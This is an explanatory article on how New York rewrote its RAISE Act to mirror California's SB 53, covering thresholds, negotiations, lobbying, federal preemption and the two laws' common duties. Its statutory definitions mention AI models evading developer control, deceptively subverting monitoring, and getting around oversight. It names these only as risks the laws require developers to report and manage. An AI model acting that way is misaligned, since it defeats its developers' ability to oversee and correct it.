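# How New York aligned its RAISE Act with California's SB 53, and what that means for federal preemption

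## California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and federal preemption

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are state laws regulating the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature rewrite it to resemble California's law. She signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has passed no comparable law. Since 2025 the White House, members of Congress and the states have argued over whether it should, and whether a federal law should override state laws.

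### Frontier models and the 10^26 line

Both statutes define a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. During training, the developer runs large amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts its numerical parameters, called weights, until its outputs improve. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would take just under four months of continuous running to reach the threshold. The count includes the original training run and later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the developer adapts the model with narrower data or by rewarding good answers.

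The 10^26 threshold comes from President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which used it to identify frontier models. Most state bills still take their threshold from that order, though President Donald Trump has since revoked it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the think tank CSIS. The European Union set the threshold for its heaviest duties ten times lower, at 10^25. Compute is appealing partly because a developer can estimate it before training begins. SB 53 includes such early certainty, along with verifiability by outsiders, among the criteria for any later revision of its definitions.

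Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and better training methods produce more capable models with fewer operations. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26. Releasing models below the threshold does not take a company outside either law if it has trained even one model above it. But the duty to publish a report on a new model applies only if the model meets the statutory definition of a frontier model, so a developer could release one of the best models in the world without having to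 publish a report on it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definition.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Large frontier developers have heavier duties. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that companies that only use other firms' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers.

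### What the two laws are for

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information, according to the legislative findings reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The law protects employee whistleblowers, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

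The rewritten RAISE Act has the same purpose as SB 53 and repeats long passages of its text. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which made the changes, repeats SB 53's requirements for a framework, a transparency report and incident reports, and applies them to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York. Developers must report incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS) within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

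Both statutes define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in similar form.

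A critical safety incident is one of four events:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

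### From a veto to two statutes

Before SB 53, California considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, introduced in February 2024. According to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025), it was the first American bill aimed specifically at extreme risks from frontier models. It would have made developers liable for critical harms that their models caused or materially enabled, and required them to build in a way to shut the models down fully. It would also have required cloud computing providers to monitor what their customers were training. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million.

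Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that a test based on cost and scale could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

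At Newsom's request, three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, then led a study of what the state should do instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published on 17 June 2025, endorsed no bill. Its principle was "trust but verify", meaning that developers should disclose how they handle safety, outsiders should be able to check, whistleblowers should be protected, and government should collect reports of harm after release. Bommasani and colleagues conceded that thresholds are "often imperfect but necessary" and urged lawmakers to provide for changing them. They also advised states to work toward harmonizing their rules, which they considered critical to reducing the burden on developers.

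SB 53 follows much of this advice. It drops SB 1047's liability and shutdown rules and keeps the 10^26 threshold that Newsom had criticized, but adds a yearly review of it. Newsom signed the bill exactly one year after the veto. The California Governor's Office, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the law as filling a gap the federal government had left. In the signing statement, which the Future of Privacy Forum quotes in *California’s SB 53*, Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states.

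New York's legislature had already passed its own bill in June 2025. That version would have applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, whatever their revenue, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. In July, Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote that sharply different state laws would create the patchwork that advocates of a federal ban feared, while similar laws could make it easier to agree on a common standard. That winter, Hochul and the legislature negotiated changes that brought New York's bill close to California's text.

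### A ban, a ceiling or a floor

Federal law can displace, or preempt, state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for Congress, distinguishes express preemption, where the text of a federal statute or regulation displaces state law, from implied preemption, where courts infer the displacement. Courts may infer it because federal rules leave no room in a field for state ones, because a company cannot comply with both, or because the state law is an obstacle to a federal goal. A federal AI statute could therefore override state laws without mentioning them. In both express and implied preemption, the purpose of Congress decides whether state law is displaced. The Supreme Court has presumed, though not consistently, that Congress does not intend to displace the states'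 traditional powers over health and safety unless it makes that intention clear.

Proposals to preempt state AI laws take three forms, and much of the argument turns on which one a speaker has in mind.

A bare ban stops states from regulating but sets no federal rule to replace theirs. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium of this kind on state AI laws, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1.

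A federal ceiling sets a national standard and prohibits states from going beyond it. Duke University's *Understanding Federal Preemption* (2022) uses the federal law on cigarette labels as its example. The FRONTIER Act, a 2026 House bill, would create a version for frontier AI by barring new substantive state obligations.

A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed. The public health law group ChangeLab Solutions notes that under the Clean Water Act, states may not adopt weaker pollution standards than the federal ones but may adopt stronger ones, and have done so. Drafters usually create such a floor with a savings clause, a provision that exempts certain state laws from preemption.

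If Congress required developers to report incidents within 15 days but let states set stricter rules, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. If Congress barred stricter state rules, New York's deadline would be preempted, and California's would at most duplicate the federal one. If Congress banned state rules without setting its own, both deadlines would disappear and no legal duty to report would replace them.

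The main argument for preemption is that a company offering the same model across the country must comply with a patchwork of state AI rules. Supporters say the cost of complying slows development and weighs most on small firms, so one national rule should replace the state rules.

### The executive order of 11 December 2025

President Trump adopted that objection in Executive Order 14365, signed eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) cites the problem of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard". To counter state laws until Congress enacts one, the order told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States with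 laws on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, and agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are exposed to the executive order through their disclosure requirements. The order required the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. Several other passages concern state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does. *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, by Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, described a Justice Department suit against the RAISE Act as likely.

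An executive order directs federal officials but does not repeal state statutes. This one does not claim to, and it requires officials to carry it out "consistent with applicable law". The task force can sue, but a judge decides whether the state law stands. Agencies can preempt state law only with power that Congress has given them, and they can withhold grants only as far as federal law allows. For preemption beyond those limits, the order directs White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress. SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks after the order was signed, and New York finished rewriting the RAISE Act in March.

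Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, has repeatedly made this point, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt parts of a law like Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the commission had no such authority.

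Federal pressure can still affect state law without a court ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's act, which was broader than SB 53 and had been singled out in the order. Colorado's legislature replaced the act with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The legislature had already been amending the act, so the lawsuits may explain only part of the change.

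### Timeline to December 2026

The dates for New York's rewrite come from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- June 2025: New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act. California's expert report appears on 17 June.
- Summer 2025: the Senate rejects the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
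- 11 December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365.
- 19 December 2025: Hochul signs the RAISE Act, with the rewrite agreed.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- 6 January 2026: New York legislators introduce the rewrite, which clears its second chamber on 11 March.
- 20 March 2026: the White House publishes its recommendations for a federal AI law.
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs the rewrite.
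- 4 June 2026: a bipartisan House draft would preempt state laws for three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- 1 July 2026: the Federal Trade Commission votes to seek comment on its policy statement.
- 19 November 2026: Representative Lori Trahan, co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, calls for a federal floor that would leave more protective state laws standing.
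- December 2026: SB 53 is in force, the RAISE Act is weeks from taking effect, and Congress has enacted no statute that preempts either.

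## How New York rewrote a bill it had already passed

New York used a chapter amendment to rewrite the RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025, and the rewritten version takes effect in January 2027. Every act a governor signs becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws, and the RAISE Act became chapter 699 of 2025. A chapter amendment is a second bill that changes such a chapter on terms the governor and legislative leaders agreed on before the governor signed the original. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the governor signs the original bill as it passed, and the leaders introduce the agreed changes separately. Those changes may be technical or, as with the RAISE Act, may replace nearly everything.

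A veto would have stopped the bill unless two-thirds of each house voted to override it. A line-item veto lets a governor strike part of a bill without the legislature's consent, but in New York it applies only to spending items. Dayen, executive editor of *The American Prospect*, described Hochul's power to edit the bill as a form of line-item veto, but added that both sides had to agree to her edits. She could also propose new language, which no veto allows. Legislatures often amend existing laws, but usually because experience or opinion has changed since they passed them. Hochul made this amendment a condition of signing the bill.

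### Six steps and an unenforceable promise

Two legislative trackers, PRIA's *New York S 6953* and BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), record most of the dates.

1. Both houses passed the bill on 12 June 2025, the Senate by 58 votes to 1.
2. The legislature delivered it to Hochul on 9 December. A bill that has passed can wait until the governor asks for it, which is how this one went undecided for six months. Delivery gave her ten days, not counting Sundays, and so until 20 December.
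3. Hochul sent back a marked-up text, or redline, that same Tuesday, and the two sides negotiated.
4. She signed the original bill on 19 December and issued an approval memorandum, a short statement of her objections and of the agreement she had reached.
5. Legislators introduced the second bill in the Assembly on 6 January 2026 and in the Senate, as S8828, on 8 January. The Senate passed it on 28 January and the Assembly on 11 March.
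6. Hochul signed it on 27 March, and it became chapter 96 of 2026.

Hochul made her December signature conditional on the agreement with lawmakers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). That condition was political, because an approval memorandum is not a statute and no agreement can oblige a legislature to pass one. Once she signed, the June text was law and she could no longer veto it. If lawmakers had done nothing in January, the stricter version they had originally wanted would have remained law.

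Legislative leaders kept the bargain, most likely because they will need the governor to sign future bills. If they had broken their promise to amend this one, they could have expected a veto the next time they made such a promise. Hochul had her own reason to sign the second bill, since refusing would have left in place the text she had objected to.

The Senate's record shows how routine such promises are. In the transcript, New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2026), S8828 comes up on 28 January in a run of similar bills, at least nine of which amend a 2025 law or take effect together with one. The secretary read the title, "an act to amend the General Business Law", and called the roll without any debate. The bill passed 58 to 1, with Senator Walczyk opposed, as he was to most of the similar bills that afternoon. The Senate had passed the June text by the same margin, so the votes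 don't show which version senators preferred.

### The June text

Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill. When Bores introduced it, he wrote that AI companies should have a safety plan, have outsiders review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major incidents. Amendments removed the outside audits and the whistleblower protections before the June vote, according to MultiState. Bores's office believed that New York labor law already covered most of the whistleblower section.

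The bill that passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), used a company's spending to determine whether the law would apply to it. A frontier model had to pass the same 10^26 threshold as in California and also have a compute cost above $100 million. The bill calculated this cost by pricing the final training run at average published U.S. cloud computing rates, so a company that owned its chips could not lower it by counting only its running costs. The bill defined a large developer as anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models.

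The bill also covered some models made by knowledge distillation, which means using a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million.

The bill defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. If another person inflicted the harm, the developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety procedures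 could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm.

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to implement a written safety and security protocol and publish a redacted version. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could demand a copy redacted only where federal law required it. The developer also had to keep records of its safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them, and set up safeguards against unreasonable risk of critical harm.

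At that point, the bill barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if deployment would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included a company's own use of a model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance, so the ban could have applied to a model that was never released to the public. The attorney general could seek a court order and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

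Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, which the Future of Privacy Forum published before the December talks, lists this bar under "strict liability", but that label is too strong. Under strict liability, a developer is responsible for a result however careful it was, whereas the bill's test was whether the risk was unreasonable, so a developer could defend its precautions. But the bill didn't define "unreasonable", and a developer would have had to judge it before release with a $10 million penalty at stake.

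### Ten days in December

Hochul's redline crossed out the whole bill and replaced it with SB 53, nearly word for word. Lapowsky first reported this for the news site Transformer in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act...*, citing two people who had reviewed the document. Bloomberg Government's reporters then saw the proposed changes themselves, and *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) confirmed that they closely mirrored the California law. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that the redline deleted a requirement to report security incidents, while Dayen reported that it kept incident reporting and lengthened the deadline to 15 days. Dayen's account is consistent with a text copied from SB 53.

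The governor at first treated the redline as her best offer, but the legislators could not accept weakening the bill that much, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). One of Lapowsky's sources described the message as "Take it or leave it." Another saw little difference between signing the redline and vetoing the bill. SB 53 already applied to the large developers, so copying it would mainly have let New York's attorney general punish violations too.

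The stalemate ended in the week before the deadline. Bores said that he, Gounardes and Hochul negotiated that week. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) dated the agreement on the revised bill to 19 December, the day Hochul signed. The compromise was still based on SB 53 but restored a few of the legislature's provisions.

| | June text | Hochul's redline | December compromise |
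|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a large developer | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million in compute cost | No special rule | No special rule |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Barred | Not barred | Not barred |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
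| Is reasonable belief that an incident occurred enough to require a report? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safety plan | A protocol that would appropriately reduce risk | How the developer "approaches" risks | "In detail", how it "handles" them |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The sponsors also won the new DFS office, which can write rules and is funded by fees on developers. Gounardes told City & State New York that the office's authority was broader than anything in California's law. The office may be the sponsors' most valuable gain, because it can add reporting requirements later without another vote of the legislature. The wording changes are harder to assess. A company can describe its "approach" to a risk in general principles, while a detailed account of how it "handles" the risk should describe actual practice. How much more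 companies disclose will depend on what the office and the attorney general accept.

The 72-hour deadline is a smaller victory than it looks, because the compromise shortened the list of events developers must report. The June text required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. The compromise requires a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The June text also covered critical failures of technical controls on the same terms, but the final list does not include them separately. Lapowsky's statement that the redline required disclosure only after harm had occurred is nearly right. The exception is a provision kept from SB 53, which covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

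The largest loss was the rule that could bar a developer from releasing a model. A developer must now publish its risk assessments, but neither the redline nor the compromise stops it from releasing a model that did badly in them. The rewrite also removed the duty to put appropriate safeguards in place, the requirement to keep replicable test records, and the attorney general's express power to seek a court order.

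Replacing the spending test with a revenue test also lifted the heaviest duties from companies that train powerful models on investors' money before they have many customers. The sponsors had wanted to cover those companies, as well as Chinese developers with lower revenues. One of Lapowsky's sources said of the missing distillation rule, "They just let China off the hook." The June text would have done less against such companies than the quote suggests, because its duties applied only to large developers. A company that distilled a model for $6 million would have been exempt unless its total spending on frontier models passed $100 million.

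New York also gained some things by copying California. Gluck points out that SB 53 required transparency reports from every frontier developer and regular summaries of the risks from large developers' internal use of their models, neither of which was in the June text. SB 53's casualty threshold was about half that of the June text, and its list of dangers included a model evading its developer's control.

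### Reasons and lobbying

In her approval memorandum, Hochul objected that the June text would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). The complaint has some basis, since Gluck had found SB 53 more prescriptive about what a safety document must contain and thought the June text's looser list could leave companies unsure how to comply. But a lack of specificity does not explain cutting the maximum penalty by 90%. It was also a reason to define "unreasonable risk" more precisely, but Hochul removed the bar on release instead.

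Hochul gave a different reason publicly. She said that building on California's framework would create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that technology lobbyists had similarly been arguing for uniform state bills to give the industry certainty. Uniformity explains the redline much better than specificity does, because it requires matching California's text whether or not that text is the best one. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result.

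The sponsors argued that the law should require more than California's. When the Senate passed the bill in June, Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, compared releasing AI without a safety plan to letting a child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags. After the compromise, Bores said it had proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety" but a first step. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that labor groups, investors, some startups and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had backed the bill, and cited polling that put support among New Yorkers at 84%.

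Opponents spent heavily, though how much went toward this one bill is unclear. The sponsors said in their signing-day release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill. Lapowsky reports that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 in 2025 to oppose AI regulation in New York. In the week of the redline, Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched an advertisement against Bores, who was running for Congress, saying the RAISE Act would create "a chaotic patchwork of state rules".

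Both sides also raised money for Hochul. Dayen reported that Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who opposed the bill, and Tech:NYC, the city's technology association, held fundraisers for her. Bores held one that brought in $250,000. Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said that donations had no effect on government decisions.

One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared the governor. Only the timing supports this, and it could be explained equally well by the bill reaching her desk that week or by Trump being about to sign his order against state AI laws. It is clearer that the redline gave the industry most of what it had asked for. It may even have gone further than some lobbyists wanted, since Lapowsky's sources said Tech:NYC had preferred some of the June text's language to SB 53's. But Dayen notes that a representative of the group had publicly called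 for a bill closer to California's.

### How S8828 replaced the June text

S8828 replaces the June text rather than editing it line by line. Its full title, given in New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), lists new requirements for developers, a new effective date for the 2025 act, and a repeal. Section 1 contains legislative findings. Section 2 repeals Article 44-B of the General Business Law, which contained the June text, and inserts a new Article 44-B under the same name. Section 3 moves the effective date of the 2025 act from the ninetieth day after signing to 1 January 2027. Section 4 keeps the rest of the act in force if a court strikes down part of it.

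Under Section 5, the change of date takes effect immediately, postponing the 2025 act. The findings, the new article and the severability clause take effect on the same day as that act, so the new text replaces the old on the day the old text would have begun to apply.

For that to work cleanly, Hochul had to sign S8828 before the old text took effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after 19 December 2025. The legislature delivered the bill to her on 20 March, and she signed it a week later, so on paper the June text was in force for eight days, including its bar on release and its $30 million penalties. According to BillTrack50, another chapter amendment that the Senate passed the same January afternoon, also to postpone a 90-day date, became law on 13 February. The Assembly did not pass S8828 until 11 March, and the bill took nine more days to reach the governor.

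Section 3 does not address the eight days from 19 to 26 March. The natural reading is that it took the June text out of force again on 27 March, until section 2 repeals that text on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine, writing after the March signing, gives the January date and does not mention the gap. A lawyer could argue that a developer remains liable for a violation during those eight days, but the attorney general would have to sue under a text that the state had already agreed to abandon.

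### Commentary from the winter

Between the two signatures, the enacted text and the agreed text differed, and commentators described one, the other or a mixture. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) noted that Hochul had reportedly signed the June version and explained that version's "large developer" threshold. Berman and Oberfield described the negotiated penalties but said the law would be enforceable 90 days after signing. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, gave the January 2027 date and treated the agreed changes as the "final text" more than three months before they became law.

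Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* warned that the agreed revisions were not yet part of the enacted law, and a note in the National Law Review distinguished the statute "as literally enacted" from the amendments lawmakers had promised. Bill trackers can still mislead readers because the June text still has its own page. PRIA, for example, marks S6953 as having become law and lists penalties of up to $30 million.

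Vocabulary is the quickest way to tell which version an author means. The June version uses "large developer", "critical harm" and "safety and security protocol". The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 uses SB 53's terms, which are "large frontier developer", "catastrophic risk" and "frontier AI framework".

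## What the two laws now require in common

The rewrite gave New York nearly all of California's definitions and most of its duties. From January 2027, a developer can meet both states' publication requirements with one set of documents. It must still send confidential reports to each state separately, and neither state accepts compliance with the other's law in place of its own.

### Four degrees of alignment

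People who call two laws aligned may mean any of four things:

- **Same words.** The texts match, apart from drafting style.
- **Same duty.** The texts differ but ask for the same thing, which leaves lawyers some room to argue that they don't.
- **Recognition.** One state treats compliance with the other's law as compliance with its own, much as states honor each other's driver's licenses.
- **Shared regulator.** One body receives every filing and interprets the rules for both states.

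States do not automatically recognize each other's rules when the texts match, and they can do so even when the texts differ. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) with the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| Provision | Degree | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of frontier model, both tiers of developer, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident | Same words | Nothing of substance |
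| Ten topics of the frontier AI framework | Same words for the topics, same duty overall | California asks how a developer "approaches" them, New York "in detail" how it "handles" them |
| Transparency report | Same words | California also encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice |
| Redactions | Same words | Nothing of substance |
| False or misleading statements | Same words | Nothing of substance |
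| Contents of an incident report | Same words | Recipient and deadline |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Same duty | New York's office must agree to any schedule other than quarterly |
| No private lawsuits over these duties | Same duty | California reserves penalty suits for its attorney general; New York rules out a private right of action |

Neither statute recognizes the other state's law or creates a shared regulator. Each state may let developers follow a designated federal rule on incident reporting instead of its own, but not the other state's rule. New York's office may pass reports to "other governmental entities", which could include Cal OES. California's list of recipients includes "appropriate state agencies", which most naturally means California's own. Even if the two offices exchanged reports, a developer would still have to file with both.

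### Two tiers of developer

In both states, a company's duties begin when it starts training a model with the intention of using more than 10^26 operations, even if it never finishes or releases the model. The company must publish transparency reports and report incidents, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so a fast-growing company may not take on the heavier duties of a large frontier developer until the year after its revenue passes the threshold. A startup that earned $400 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 would take on those duties in January 2028, however powerful its models were in 2027. The test also counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control. A small lab therefore counts as a large developer if a technology giant controls it, but may not if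 the giant holds only a minority stake without control.

The penalty clauses of both laws apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that skips its transparency report or hides an incident breaks both laws, but neither sets a penalty for the violation. New York copied this gap from California when it adopted the same two tiers of developers.

### Catastrophic risks and incidents

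Both laws set the same limits on what counts toward a catastrophic risk. Damage to intangible property counts, but a fall in a company's share price does not. Both exclude lawful federal government activity, and both exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The two laws also define the same four kinds of critical safety incident, word for word. Gluck's January 2026 comparison, written after Hochul signed the original bill, is unreliable on this point. It paraphrases California's loss-of-control provision as if loss of property were enough, and it attributes to New York a "demonstrable evidence" test from the June text.

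In both states, an incident report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. The public will see only anonymized, combined information in yearly reports, which California must produce from January 2027 and New York from January 2028.

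### The framework and its ten topics

In both states, a large frontier developer's framework must cover:

1. how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices;
2. the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. the mitigations it applies as a result;
4. how it reviews risks and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company;
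5. its use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. how it updates the framework, and when a modified model needs new disclosures;
7. how it secures unreleased model weights;
8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
9. the internal governance that ensures all this happens;
10. how it manages risk from internal use, including a model getting around oversight.

Both statutes require developers to write about these subjects, but neither sets a standard for any of them. Gluck notes that neither law requires any specific test. A developer must describe its use of outside assessors, but neither statute requires it to hire any. Gluck also doubts that New York's "handles" demands more in practice than California's "approaches", because the same topics follow both words. The words "in detail" probably matter more, because they would give New York a reason to reject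 a framework that covers each topic in only a sentence or two.

Each state's attorney general can seek penalties if a developer does not comply with its own framework. This makes the developer's promises enforceable, but it also gives the developer a reason to promise less. The developer must review its framework every year. It can weaken the framework under either law, but it must publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days.

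In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI may have violated SB 53 with its latest model releases because it had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026). If the group is right, the same omission would violate the RAISE Act once it takes effect. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee responsible for privacy and consumer protection, told an August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported.

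### Confidential summaries, redactions and lawsuits

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large frontier developer must send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The developer can set a different schedule in California by notifying Cal OES in writing, but New York's office must agree to one.

New York's version also contains an apparent copying error. California put the duty to send these summaries in its transparency section, and its public records exemption refers to that section. New York moved the duty to its reporting section, but its exemption still refers to the transparency section. A journalist who requested the summaries could argue that the exemption does not cover them. A court would probably treat the reference as a mistake, since the same law requires the office to restrict access to the summaries.

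Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The redaction clauses do not specify who may demand to see that text. The ban on false statements exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

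Neither state lets members of the public sue to collect the penalties, but California lets employees sue under its whistleblower rules, which New York did not copy.

### One release in two states

Suppose a company with $3 billion in revenue trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations and releases it to customers in both states in March 2027, with its framework already on its website. If the framework describes in detail how the company handles the ten topics, it meets New York's wording and almost certainly California's too.

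On the day of release, the company publishes a system card, a document developers commonly issue with a new model to describe its abilities and the tests they ran. Both laws accept a system card as the transparency report if it contains the required information. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. As a large developer, the company must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. If it redacts a passage about weapons, it can use the same redacted version and explanation in both states.

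The confidential filings are the same in substance, but the company must submit them to each state separately. When it assesses the risks of its own engineers' use of the model, it sends a summary to both Cal OES and DFS. If a critical safety incident occurs, it can send both offices the same description, as long as it meets New York's shorter deadline. The only filing with no California counterpart is New York's registration statement, which covers ownership and contact details.

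If a company uses one system card to comply with both laws, and the card contains a materially false claim about catastrophic risk, both states' attorneys general can seek penalties for that claim.

### Models below the threshold

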